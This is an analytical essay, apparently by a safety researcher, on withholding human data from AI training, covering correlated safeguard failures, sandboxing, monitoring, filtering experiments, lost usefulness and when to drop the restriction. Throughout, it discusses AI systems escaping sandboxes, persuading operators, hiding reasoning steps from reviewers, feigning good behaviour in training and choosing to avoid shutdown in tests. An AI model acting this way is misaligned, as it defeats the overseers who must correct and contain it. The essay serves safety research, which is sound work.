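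The wider field gives little support for relying on inspection alone. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow, and that deceptive behavior may go undetected. They are unsure whether current methods of studying a network's internal mechanisms are adequate for the most serious failures.

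The restriction does give inspectors something they lack with ordinary chatbots, a version of the system from before it could have learned much about people. They could save a copy early in training, run the same tests on it and on each later version, and look for changes. Some changes would be harmless. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for instance, could separate medical words from others without understanding medicine, so a restricted system might come to recognize text about people as unfamiliar long before it could predict anyone. Treating every such change as a failure would cause many false alarms, but waiting until the system could predict people's choices would use up part of the time developers needed to respond.

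## Which other safeguards does it strengthen, and which does it weaken?

Developers who need two weeks to respond to an alarm must rely on other safeguards in the meantime. Those safeguards work well only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Some undermine the withholding of human data because they teach the system about people.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once. (Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor.) The shared cause strikes 2 percent of the time. The rest of the time, each safeguard fails separately with a chance of about 8.2 percent. The chance that all three fail is then

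0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percent, which is twenty times the figure for independent safeguards.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness lowers the total only from 2.05 to 2.00 percent, while halving the shared cause roughly halves the total. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) makes the same point about protective barriers at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. When separate failures are rare, even a small shared cause can account for most of the risk. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and 10 percent of the time if they always failed together.

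An AI's skill at predicting people could cause several safeguards to fail at once. Withholding human data could therefore add one safeguard and, while the restriction holds, also keep the others from failing together.

However, the restriction is more likely to have failed as time passes. Suppose the chance that it has failed by month t is 1 − exp(−t/12), so that each month it has about an 8 percent chance of failing if it hasn't already. This rate is invented, like the others here. Suppose also that harm occurs only if the restriction and two other safeguards have all failed, and that each of the other two fails 10 percent of the time when needed.

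| Months | Chance that the restriction has failed | Chance of harm if the other two fail independently | Chance of harm if a fifth of their failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| 6 | 39% | 0.39% | 1.04% |
| 12 | 63% | 0.63% | 1.68% |
| 24 | 86% | 0.86% | 2.29% |

After five to six weeks, the restriction is more likely to have failed than either of the other two safeguards. The total then moves toward the figure for those two alone, which is 1 percent if they are independent and 2.65 percent if they are not. The last column is probably closer to the truth, because a system that has learned to predict people has gained a skill that could defeat both.

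Two assumptions behind the table favor the restriction. The first is that a system ignorant of people can do no harm, although such a system could still cause a lot of damage by seizing resources. The second is that the monthly chance of failure stays constant, although a system that grew more capable would probably learn about people faster. A good safeguard to combine with the restriction would still work against a system that understands people, and would not itself teach the system about them.

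### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how safeguards affect one another. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied checks on AI agents, systems that can take actions such as deleting a database. Developers often pass each proposed action through a set of fixed rules and then ask one or more language models to judge it. Yang ran 1,119 actions through a rule layer and four such judges. Any two judges tended to miss the same dangerous actions several times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The rule layer and a single judge missed the same actions only about as often as they would have with independent errors.

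Yang also found that adding rules made the rule layer more accurate but did not make the whole arrangement safer, because the added rules caught nothing that the judges missed. The study did not test the checks against anyone trying to defeat them, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

Some of the overlap arises because certain cases are hard for every safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found this for seven defenses against prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses software written and tested by AI, cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favors models that resemble it.

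These findings suggest pairing the restriction with safeguards of a different kind. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends varying the technologies, signals or power supplies of physical barriers so that they are less likely to fail together. The restriction might itself add some variety, because a reviewing model trained on human text would have little in common with a system trained on equations, and the two might make different mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this. The reviewing model's verdicts would also have to be kept out of the system's training.

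### Safeguards that gain from the system's ignorance

Isolation, formal checking and narrow task limits all work without a human model. Withholding human data helps each of them, though for different reasons.

A sandbox can fail because of a flaw in its software or because somebody opens it. The restriction makes it harder for the system to talk somebody into opening the sandbox. It does nothing about software flaws, and a system trained heavily on code might be good at finding them. The sandbox also helps the restriction by keeping out search tools, stray documents and other AI systems.

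Withholding human data and containing the system protect each other, so their failures are not independent. A system that escapes through a software flaw can read about people, and one that has learned about people may persuade someone to let it out. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026 shows how one technical lapse could defeat both safeguards. Developers should therefore not count them as two full layers of protection.

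Formal checking, in which a program verifies a proof, gains less from the restriction because it depends less on human judgment. But people still have to decide what the system should prove. A proof that the pressure in a pipe never exceeds a limit doesn't help if the real danger is that the pressure drops too low. A system that could predict what its reviewers overlook might propose a specification with a gap they would miss, while a restricted system would leave such a gap only by accident. Formal checking also reveals very little about people to the system and would keep working after the restriction failed.

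Narrow task limits have similar advantages. A system that may only choose girder sizes from a list can't write text to persuade anyone, and its operators have little reason to write to it. These limits would still apply once the system understood people, although it might by then be better at getting its operators to loosen them.

While the restriction holds, it strengthens human review of finished results more than any other safeguard, because reviewers' approval is better evidence that a design is good. Review also loses the most when the restriction fails. Developers could prolong the benefit by keeping reviewers' verdicts from the system. For example, a reviewer can decide whether a town should build a transit line without that decision ever being used to train the system.

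Withholding human data might also strengthen monitoring. Rathi and Radford suggest that a very capable model without knowledge of a subject would have to work the subject out at length in its written reasoning, which would give a monitor more reasoning to examine. An ordinary chatbot can flatter a reviewer without any visible deliberation, but a restricted system might first have to write down that the last three rejected designs had long parts lists, and then work out why. This is a conjecture about models far more capable than the ones they trained, and it helps only if the system reasons in a form that inspectors can read.

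### Safeguards that teach the system about people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback conflicts with the restriction most directly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human judges with an AI system, but it still conflicts because the AI judge applies written principles, sometimes called a constitution, that describe what people value, and it learned to apply them from human text. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner, so the systems learn what convinces that judge.

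Developers who adopt the restriction would have to give up most of these methods, but they might lose less protection than the number of methods suggests, because several share the same weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system, are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. These include a very large jump in ability, deception that emerges early in training, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses were iterated distillation and amplification, which Shah and Garrabrant compared with the restriction, and an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals. Both were also burdensome, and developers would be reluctant to adopt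 them. The comparison rests on reasoning, not experiments, and is presented as highly exploratory. It did not include withholding human data, which would probably belong with the burdensome techniques.

Withholding human data also conflicts, less obviously, with human review of the system's reasoning. In the 2021 conversation, Shah and Garrabrant agreed that feedback on how a system reasons conveys far more about people than feedback on its results. A reviewer can judge results by standards that have little to do with people, such as whether a bridge carries its load, which a program could also check. There seems to be no comparable standard for good reasoning, so a reviewer who grades each step has to rely on what strikes her as sensible, clear or suspicious, and her grades pass those habits on to the system. Garrabrant thought this would happen even if the task were pure physics, because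 the oversight itself would give the system information about people that the task left out.

Suppose a reviewer marks down any derivation longer than a page because she finds long ones hard to follow. The system learns to write short derivations, as she wanted, but it also learns at what length she loses track. That would be useful to a system that later tried to hide a step.

Garrabrant considered one exception. People might share a core of sound decision-making that is not specific to humans, even if they cannot write it down as code. If reviewers followed only that core, their feedback would reveal little about them. He did not claim that such a core exists, and he thought that overseeing a system would draw on more than that. Shah began the conversation with a stronger claim for human oversight and said afterwards that he had not appreciated how much information about people oversight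 would convey.

Avoiding this feedback brings back the danger Garrabrant saw in the restriction, that a system would reason by methods nobody understands. Shah noted that developers could run iterated distillation and amplification with feedback only on results, or even with an automatic score instead of a person. But he and Garrabrant both thought the method's supporters would lose interest in this version, since supervising the reasoning is much of the method's point.

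Developers might keep part of the benefit by reading the system's reasoning without grading it. Inspectors would look for signs of a human model and could shut the system down, but they would never use their findings to adjust it. Developers would still be selecting between versions, as Kumar and Garrabrant conceded in 2019, and that selection would grow stronger with each version they discarded.

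### Three experiments on combining safeguards

No published experiment has combined other safeguards with the removal of data about people. The closest evidence comes from models of a few billion parameters whose developers removed text about biology, medicine or AI from the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models trained without dangerous biology could use it when it was supplied to them. They had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, which a nonexpert would find easy with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to read. Models with circuit breaking, the method that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject, answered poorly even when given the abstract.

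Further training quickly undid circuit breaking but not filtering. Filtering failed when attackers supplied the missing text, though circuit breaking still worked. Using both protected against each of these attacks separately. Models with both also resisted attacks better than models with filtering alone when attackers put sixteen worked examples in the prompt or manipulated the models' internal states. But no combination withstood an attacker who first retrained the model on the missing subject and then supplied the abstract.

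A restricted system could face a similar combination if its developers trained new versions on operators' messages and somebody later gave it a psychology textbook. Circuit breaking would be an awkward remedy because, like suppression, it requires showing the system the kind of material its developers want to withhold.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had an AI model rewrite the withheld biology documents, producing one version with subtle errors and another with drastic changes, and mixed these into the later part of training. This did little to suppress the dangerous knowledge, and further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspected that even incorrect text had made the models more familiar with the subject. Developers who hoped to mislead a restricted system with false accounts of human behavior might have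 the same problem.

Rathi and Radford obtained a more encouraging result when they combined filtering with training to refuse. They trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse common medical questions in a single sentence and answer ordinary requests as usual, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. Models pretrained with medical words blanked out refused medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, and they did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. A model pretrained with whole medical documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

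The researchers attribute the better result to the models' ability to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Developers might similarly train a restricted system to stop and raise an alarm whenever it received what looked like human writing. The alarm would be crude. The filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a restricted system might not be able to accept building regulations and reject personal letters. The training would also have to include some human writing.

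Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied behavior instead of knowledge. Language models read many accounts, from research papers to science fiction, of AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and might learn to behave like those systems. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the models read about AI. For one model, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile intelligent machines, which affected 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. They trained another on all the original data plus extra documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well.

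The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. The bad action always offered something tempting, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown.

| Model's reading about AI | Bad choices, situations like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
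| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The advantage persisted after further training in helpfulness and safety. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on unchanged data. Tice and colleagues caution that choosing between two written options is a simple test that measures what a model tends to choose rather than what it could carry out, and that their models were far behind leading ones.

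Developers who withheld human data could not train a system on stories about an AI dealing honestly with people, because those stories are themselves human data. They might need this training less at first, since a system that has read no stories about AI has not learned to imitate the badly behaved AIs in them. But it could still come to value resources or its own survival, and it would have no examples of an AI giving them up.

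### Whether a system must know about a harm to avoid it

These results bear on an objection to data filtering in general, that a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues describe two research groups that proposed this to explain why removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. One result from Tice and colleagues fits the idea. A model trained on extra stories about AI systems misbehaving at first made bad choices 51 percent of the time, more than the model with unchanged data. After the usual safety training, it made fewer. The extra stories may have made the behavior easier for the later training to target.

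O'Brien and colleagues reply that the objection may hold for dispositions but not for precise facts, a hypothesis they offer to reconcile their results with those of the other groups. A model needs no special knowledge to write an insult or go along with a harmful request, so removing some documents will not reliably prevent either. But however willing it is to help, it cannot give the steps of a laboratory procedure that it has never read and cannot work out. Rathi and Radford suggest why refusal might follow the same division. An insult mostly uses familiar words, so a model has to have seen cruelty to recognize it, whereas a medical question contains words that a filtered model hardly knows.

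Filtering is well suited to withholding precise knowledge that could help a system manipulate people, such as published persuasion techniques and details of how a laboratory monitors its models. But withholding human data also removes material from which the system might learn restraint. Not misleading people who trust it is a disposition the system can hardly acquire without some idea of what they believe. This loss matters little while the system has no model of people. Once it has one, it may be able to manipulate them before any training has discouraged it from doing so.

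Developers could prepare for this by keeping the missing safeguards ready. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that some methods are worth holding in reserve in case conditions change, as well as combining from the start. While human data is withheld, a team could write the principles, recruit the reviewers and test the whole procedure on an ordinary model that never has contact with the restricted one.

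Late training in good behavior can work, at least in small models. When Tice and colleagues added their examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, the models made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time after safety training, compared with 13.2 percent when the examples were present throughout. But these models had trained on human text from the start, so the examples only had to change their predictions of how an AI behaves. A restricted system would also have to learn about people for the first time.

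A restricted system might also have settled on goals of its own by the time it receives human data. Tice and colleagues discuss the danger that a model will recognize it is in training and feign good behavior to keep its preferences from being changed. They suggest that a model is less likely to do this if it starts the later training with values close to the ones its developers want. A restricted system would start with whatever values it had picked up from mathematics and simulations, and it would be learning how to feign good behavior from the same human data meant to teach it to behave well.

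## What does an AI without human data lose in usefulness?

Withholding human data would make an AI less useful, and developers would also lose the chance to teach it good behavior. In the experiments on biology and medicine, filtering out one narrow subject reduced usefulness only slightly, but withholding human data is a far broader restriction. Most of the difficulties that Kumar and Garrabrant list in *Thoughts on Human Models* concern usefulness.

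### Saying what people want

A system that learns from people's choices and ratings gets direct information about useful behavior. Without it, somebody has to turn each task into a precise problem that does not refer to people. Kumar and Garrabrant did not see how to automate this step without a human model. Because written objectives tend to be incomplete, researchers had moved toward vaguer instructions, which leave the system to work out what users mean.

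*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a system has to understand its user's intentions to distinguish surprising solutions that developers want from ones they don't, such as getting a high score by exploiting a bug in its simulator. The paper's example of a welcome surprise is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor.

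Go does not require this understanding, because the rules determine who has won and people accept any legal win. Lacking it becomes a problem when a system can meet the written goal and still disappoint the person who wrote it. One commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that even the transit example is fairly mild, since travel time and reliability capture much of what makes a network good without mentioning anyone's opinions. Nobody has a similarly short list of measures for a good school or a fair contract.

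Another commenter doubted that even safety rules could avoid referring to people. A measure of side effects has to count some changes, such as a broken vase, and ignore others, such as dust settling on a shelf, and which changes it counts depends on what people value. A participant replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, not to make everything independent of people. On that view, a system can safely contain the rule that vases matter if it cannot predict the engineer who wrote the rule.

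Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out that even a system that could prove any theorem, or manufacture objects atom by atom, would not obviously lead to a world in which people's values are realized if it did not encode those values. Collman later raised a similar difficulty about making the world safe.

### How much a system has to be told

Shah made a more general argument in a long comment under the post, which he summarized in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He argued that people want very specific behavior from AI systems, so a useful system needs a lot of information about what they want. If it understands that information, it has a human model, even if nobody built one on purpose. A system without a human model will therefore be less useful, and people will use something else.

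He counted this information in bits, each of which halves the options. If N behaviors are possible and M of them would satisfy the user, the system needs

log₂(N / M) bits

to be sure of choosing a satisfactory one. Suppose there are 2^30 possible layouts for a train station, or about a billion, and passengers would be happy with 64 of them. The system then needs 24 bits. Load limits, a budget and a maximum walking distance might supply 14. That leaves 65,536 layouts that meet every written rule, including the 64 good ones. If the system picked one of these at random, the chance that passengers would like it would be about one in a thousand.

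In this invented example, reviewers could supply the missing ten bits from outside the system, by rejecting layouts and keeping their verdicts from it. They would have to look at about a thousand layouts, on average, to find a good one, or about eight if the written rules left only three bits missing. Reviewers can therefore complete a nearly finished specification by hand, but they cannot make up for a poor one.

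Shah thought that safety rules provide little information about what a system should do. A preference for plans with little impact, for example, rules out some behavior but hardly helps the system choose among the rest. He worried that a rule strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce a system that never did anything. In his view, research on side effects, safe interruption and containment seems to manage without human models only because its goal is to show that a system is safe, not that it is useful. He saw one possible exception, a tool that works from a formal specification, but expected its usefulness to be limited.

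However, not every fact about what people want helps a system predict them. "The bridge must carry 40 tons" describes what its users want, but a system can learn almost nothing from it about how they think. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for tasks whose requirements are mostly about people. He took a similar position in 2021, when he said that how much a system models people depends mainly on what developers ask it to do, and less on where its feedback comes from.

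### Whether physics and engineering would be enough

In their 2021 conversation, Shah and Garrabrant mostly set aside Shah's earlier comment, though Shah said he stood by it. Garrabrant partly answered it by suggesting that a restricted system might not need to do most of what people want. He thought there was a small chance that a general system that only solved physics problems would be enough to avert disaster, and that this chance deserved a lot of attention.

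He could not say how such a system would avert disaster under physics as we know it. He imagined a world with different physics, in which solving one very hard mathematical puzzle would give unlimited computing power, so a system that knew only computer science could change everything. He concluded that whether technical skill is enough depends on facts about the world, not on how intelligence works. Ben Pace, another participant, suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 would have had a large strategic advantage. Shah thought it would be hard to use the technology without already being a major power.

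Shah explained part of his doubt in a 2019 comment. A plan that changes the world has to account for how people will react to each step, and a system without a human model cannot do that. People would have to make the plan themselves, and the system could contribute only specific abilities, such as a powerful new technology. Garrabrant's Jupiter plan divides the work in the same way.

Shah and Garrabrant also disagreed about how hard such a system would be to build. Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded that modeling people might be the best way to perform well on some tasks, even when the instructions are perfectly clear. A developer who wants to automate a kind of human thinking may have to copy it, and the copy may carry information about human preferences that is hard to remove. Shah thought learning from people would usually work better, because it is much easier to learn reasoning from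 them than to discover it through a long search. Garrabrant suspected that developers could get as much from people's ideas about how to make ideal decisions as from the decisions people actually make. Shah disagreed but said he would not bet confidently either way.

### What systems have done without human text

Some of the best-known successes in AI involved little or no human writing.

| System | Task | What its developers gave it |
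|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) | Go | The rules, then games against itself |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, 2020) | Predicting protein structures | Amino acid sequences and structures from laboratory measurements |
| AlphaGeometry (DeepMind, 2024) | Olympiad geometry | Rules of geometry and 100 million computer-generated examples |
| AlphaProof (DeepMind, 2024) | Formal proofs | Code and mathematical writing, then about a million problems that a language model had put into formal notation |
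| Tiny Recursive Model (Samsung, 2025) | Grid puzzles | Puzzles with worked examples |

AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Move 37 by 100 games to none, although the earlier version had trained on games between human experts. Human data was therefore not necessary for the best play, at least in Go. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, but people first had to translate them into its notation. AlphaProof covered more of mathematics and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but DeepMind started it from a language model, so it still used human text.

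A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, and AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with measured structures. Donald Hobson, a participant in the 2021 discussion, observed that such methods suit tasks that a computer could solve by brute force with unlimited computing power. Trying every line of play would eventually solve Go, and AlphaGo Zero learned to play it well with far less computation. But a computer that tried every possible speech could not tell which ones were moving unless it had some way to judge them.

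Even in a game, a system can struggle without human data if it has to play alongside people. Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll tested whether programs trained by playing against themselves would work well with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish “Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them”* (2019), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, reports that it was important to model the human player and that even a naive model helped significantly. A likely reason is that a program trained only with itself has learned to work with a partner that plays the same way. Unlike an opponent's mistakes in Go, which only help the program, a partner's mistakes in Overcooked hurt both players.

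Nobody appears to have published a broad test of general reasoning in a large model trained without human text. Such a model could not read most of these tests, because they are written in ordinary language. The Tiny Recursive Model may be the closest case. With only 7 million parameters, it solved about 45 percent of the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids. Many far larger language models scored lower at the time, though the best have since overtaken it. But the model only solves puzzles, and people designed the ARC-AGI puzzles around ideas that come naturally to them, such as objects and symmetry.

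The strongest general results in mathematics and research in 2026 come from language models trained on human text. GPT, Claude and Gemini models also have some of the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests. This does not show that human text is necessary, because developers have put far more money and computing power into these models than into any alternative. No one seems to have compared models trained with and without human text using equal resources. For now, the evidence favors Shah's view that human text is the easier route to general ability, but it does not show how much easier.

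### Free competitors a few months behind

A restricted system would have to compete with open-weight models as well as other companies' paid products. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and developers train these models on human text too. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

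The size of the gap depends on what researchers measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

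Developers' own comparisons can make the gap look smaller. GLM-5.2's developer placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software-engineering test. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

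The gap also changes from week to week. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the number of days since a public closed model first matched the best open model's score. The gap was 64 days on November 4, when the Chinese company Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months as the United States tightens controls on chips and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their outputs.

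Suppose free models are four months behind the best closed ones. If the restriction set a developer back three months compared with its closed rivals, its system would be one month ahead of the free models. If the setback were six months, a free model with the same abilities would already be two months old when the restricted system came out. If free models were nine months behind instead, a six-month setback would leave the restricted system three months ahead. Nobody has measured how long the setback would be. It could be years for a general system, and a specialized system might lose no time.

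Shah argued in 2019 that sacrificing this much performance makes sense only if nobody builds the most useful systems before the problems with human models are solved. He thought this might happen if governments and companies coordinated very closely, or if one developer made such a sudden leap that it could act before anyone caught up. He considered the second particularly unlikely. The best closed models are a few months ahead of free ones, which is further reason to doubt it, although Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

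Free models might also make up for some of the lost usefulness. After a restricted system finished a transit design, an ordinary chatbot could write the public notice and answer residents' questions. The restricted system would learn nothing from this as long as none of the text went back to it. Under Kumar and Garrabrant's rule, however, the chatbot could not help write the specification.

### Which uses would survive

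The restriction would do the least harm to work in which developers can state the goal in symbols and check the answer by program or experiment. A restricted system could prove theorems, search for materials that conduct electricity well, lay out circuits, check software against a written specification, or predict the weather from physical measurements. Systems with human data would not necessarily do these tasks better, because text such as novels and customer complaints contains little information about, for example, how proteins fold.

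An AI without human data could not do most work that involves other people, such as teaching a class, translating a contract, negotiating a sale or answering a customer who is angry about a late parcel. These jobs require language, and usually some idea of what the other person wants. They also make up much of what people now ask chatbots to do.

Many occupations include some tasks that require human data and some that don't. In programming, a restricted system might find a faster way to sort a billion records, but it could not fix a button that users find confusing. In medicine, it might predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein, but working out why patients stop taking their pills would require data on how people behave. Shah was skeptical of the restriction but thought it worth steering AI systems toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Developers could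 do that with ordinary models by choosing which tasks to give them.

Even in engineering, people would have to do every part of a project that concerned other people. Suppose that planning a bridge takes 100 working days, with 60 spent on calculations and 40 on consulting residents and writing reports. A restricted system that calculates 20 times faster cuts the 60 days to 3. If engineers need another 10 days to put the problem into formal notation, the project takes 53 days. An unrestricted system that did all the work 10 times faster would finish in 10 days.

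The restricted system does better when calculation takes up nearly all the time. Suppose a search for a battery material needs 990 days of calculation and 10 days of other work. Under the same assumptions, the restricted system would take 49.5 days for the calculations and 20 for the rest, or 69.5 days in total, compared with 100 for the unrestricted system. These speeds are invented, and the advantage exists only if specializing in calculation makes the restricted system better at it than its rivals.

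## When should the restriction be relaxed or dropped?

Each month that developers withhold human data, they give up some usefulness, while the protection shrinks as the system learns about people. Eventually the protection is worth less than the lost usefulness. Developers would do well to decide in advance how they will recognize that point, because pressure from customers and rivals is likely to grow. No developer appears to have published a rule for this, but a possible rule follows from the hazard model used earlier.

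### A rule for stopping

For any month, let r be the risk that the restriction removes, which is the hazard without it minus the hazard with it. Let L be the loss if a catastrophe happened, and c the usefulness that the developers give up that month, in the same units as L. They should keep the restriction while

r × L > c.

Suppose the restriction removes 0.8 percentage points of monthly risk at first, lowering the hazard from 1 to 0.2 percent. In the earlier calculation, this benefit vanished on a single day. Here it halves every six months as the system learns. Suppose also that the lost usefulness is worth 0.25 percent of L each month. If the loss at stake is $100 billion, the restriction is worth $800 million in the first month and costs $250 million. The two sides are equal when

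0.8 × 2^(−t/6) = 0.25, so t = 6 × log₂(3.2) ≈ 10 months.

Over those ten months, the restriction produces a net gain of about 2.2 percent of L. Stopping four months too early or too late would still gain about 2 percent, so developers do not need to get the date exactly right. But if they kept the restriction for more than about 26 months, they would do worse than by never adopting it.

All of these numbers are invented. The table changes one of them at a time.

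| Change to the example | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| None | Stop after 10 months |
| The risk removed halves every month | Stop after 7 weeks |
| The cost doubles every year | Stop after 7 months |
| Lost safety research adds 0.15 points to the monthly cost | Stop after 6 months |
| Other developers' systems carry half of the 1 percent risk | Stop after 4 months |
| Other developers' systems carry three-quarters of it | Do not start |
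| The loss at stake is 100 times larger | Stop after 50 months |

During pretraining, developers should compare the restriction's total benefits and drawbacks over the whole period they expect, instead of checking one month at a time. Nobody is using the system yet, so the restriction removes almost no risk, and a developer who applied the monthly check in the first month would drop the restriction just before it mattered. Monthly checks work only if the restriction, once it stops being worthwhile, never becomes worthwhile again.

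### When the cost rises

As a system becomes more capable, its developers give up more by keeping it away from work that involves people. If that loss doubled every year, they would lift the restriction after about seven months. But a more capable system would also be more dangerous without the restriction. If that danger doubled every year too, the two effects would cancel and the restriction would again last ten months.

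When to relax or drop the restriction depends on which of an AI system's abilities are growing. Getting better at customer service makes human data more valuable without adding much danger. Getting better at finding software flaws adds danger, but a system can do that work without human data, so the restriction limits its usefulness little more than before.

An assessment of the restriction's drawbacks should also include the safety research that an unrestricted system could have done. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger systems and safety research. Gan, an economist, took the scenario's numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that scenario, if the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, the hazard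 of all later models would halve every 2.9 months.

At that rate, one month of research would cut the later danger by about a fifth. If the danger were otherwise 1 percent a month for a year, a month of research would remove about 2.5 percentage points of exposure, three times what the restriction removes in its best month. A restriction that slowed the research by only 6 percent would lose roughly 0.15 points of that reduction each month, and under the rule it should end after six months. If it slowed the research by about a quarter, it would not be worth starting.

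This calculation assumes that safety research is very productive, and Gan writes that nobody has measured how much it reduces the hazard. The restriction might also slow research on deception much more than it would slow work on formal proofs.

Gan's model suggests another way to use a delay. The laboratory first spends all its computing power on safety research, then follows its original development plan some months late. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. Even with the lowest productivity at which this plan meets Gan's limits on danger and delay, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received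 over five years. A developer considering the restriction should compare it with this kind of delay as well as with carrying on as usual.

### When other developers carry the risk

Danger from other developers' systems does not by itself weaken the case for the restriction. If the 1 percent hazard in the example comes from one developer's system, the restriction lowers it by 0.8 percentage points whatever happens elsewhere.

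The restriction should end sooner if the 1 percent is the hazard from all developers together. If rivals' unrestricted systems account for half of that hazard, the restriction removes only 0.4 points at first, and under the rule it should end after four months. If they account for more than about 69 percent, the benefit never justifies what the developer gives up. However, a developer with a small share of the hazard may also have a less useful system and so give up less. If the loss shrank in proportion to that share, the restriction should again last ten months.

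The restriction does more harm if it sends work to rivals. If customers leave for unrestricted systems, and the extra use adds 0.3 points a month to the danger from those systems, the restriction removes only 0.5 points overall at first. Under the rule, it should then end after about three months.

A rival might also take the lead. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its systems. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone has about twelve months before a follower overtakes it, but this is weak confirmation because the model was set up with a twelve-month catch-up time. A restricted developer would probably lose its lead more slowly than one that paused, since its system could still advance in science and mathematics. Once a rival's unrestricted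 system was the most capable, though, the restriction would no longer cover the most dangerous system.

### Does a large enough loss mean never stopping?

If a catastrophe could kill everyone, L might seem so large that removing even a tiny risk justifies any sacrifice. The rule would then require keeping the restriction forever.

But the best stopping time increases slowly with the loss, L. Because the risk removed halves every six months, doubling L adds only six months. If L were 100 times larger, with the same lost usefulness, the developers would lift the restriction after 50 months. If L were a million times larger, they would lift it after about eleven years. Under this rule, the restriction would be permanent only if L were infinite or if it always removed some minimum amount of risk. The second condition is implausible for a system that keeps learning, since once it can predict people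 well, withholding more data about them protects nobody.

A larger loss, L, also makes the restriction more harmful whenever it slows safety research. Suppose the lost research would have removed 0.1 points of risk a month. Increasing L then increases both the benefit and the harm of the restriction. However large L becomes, the developers should drop the restriction within 18 months, when it removes only 0.1 points a month.

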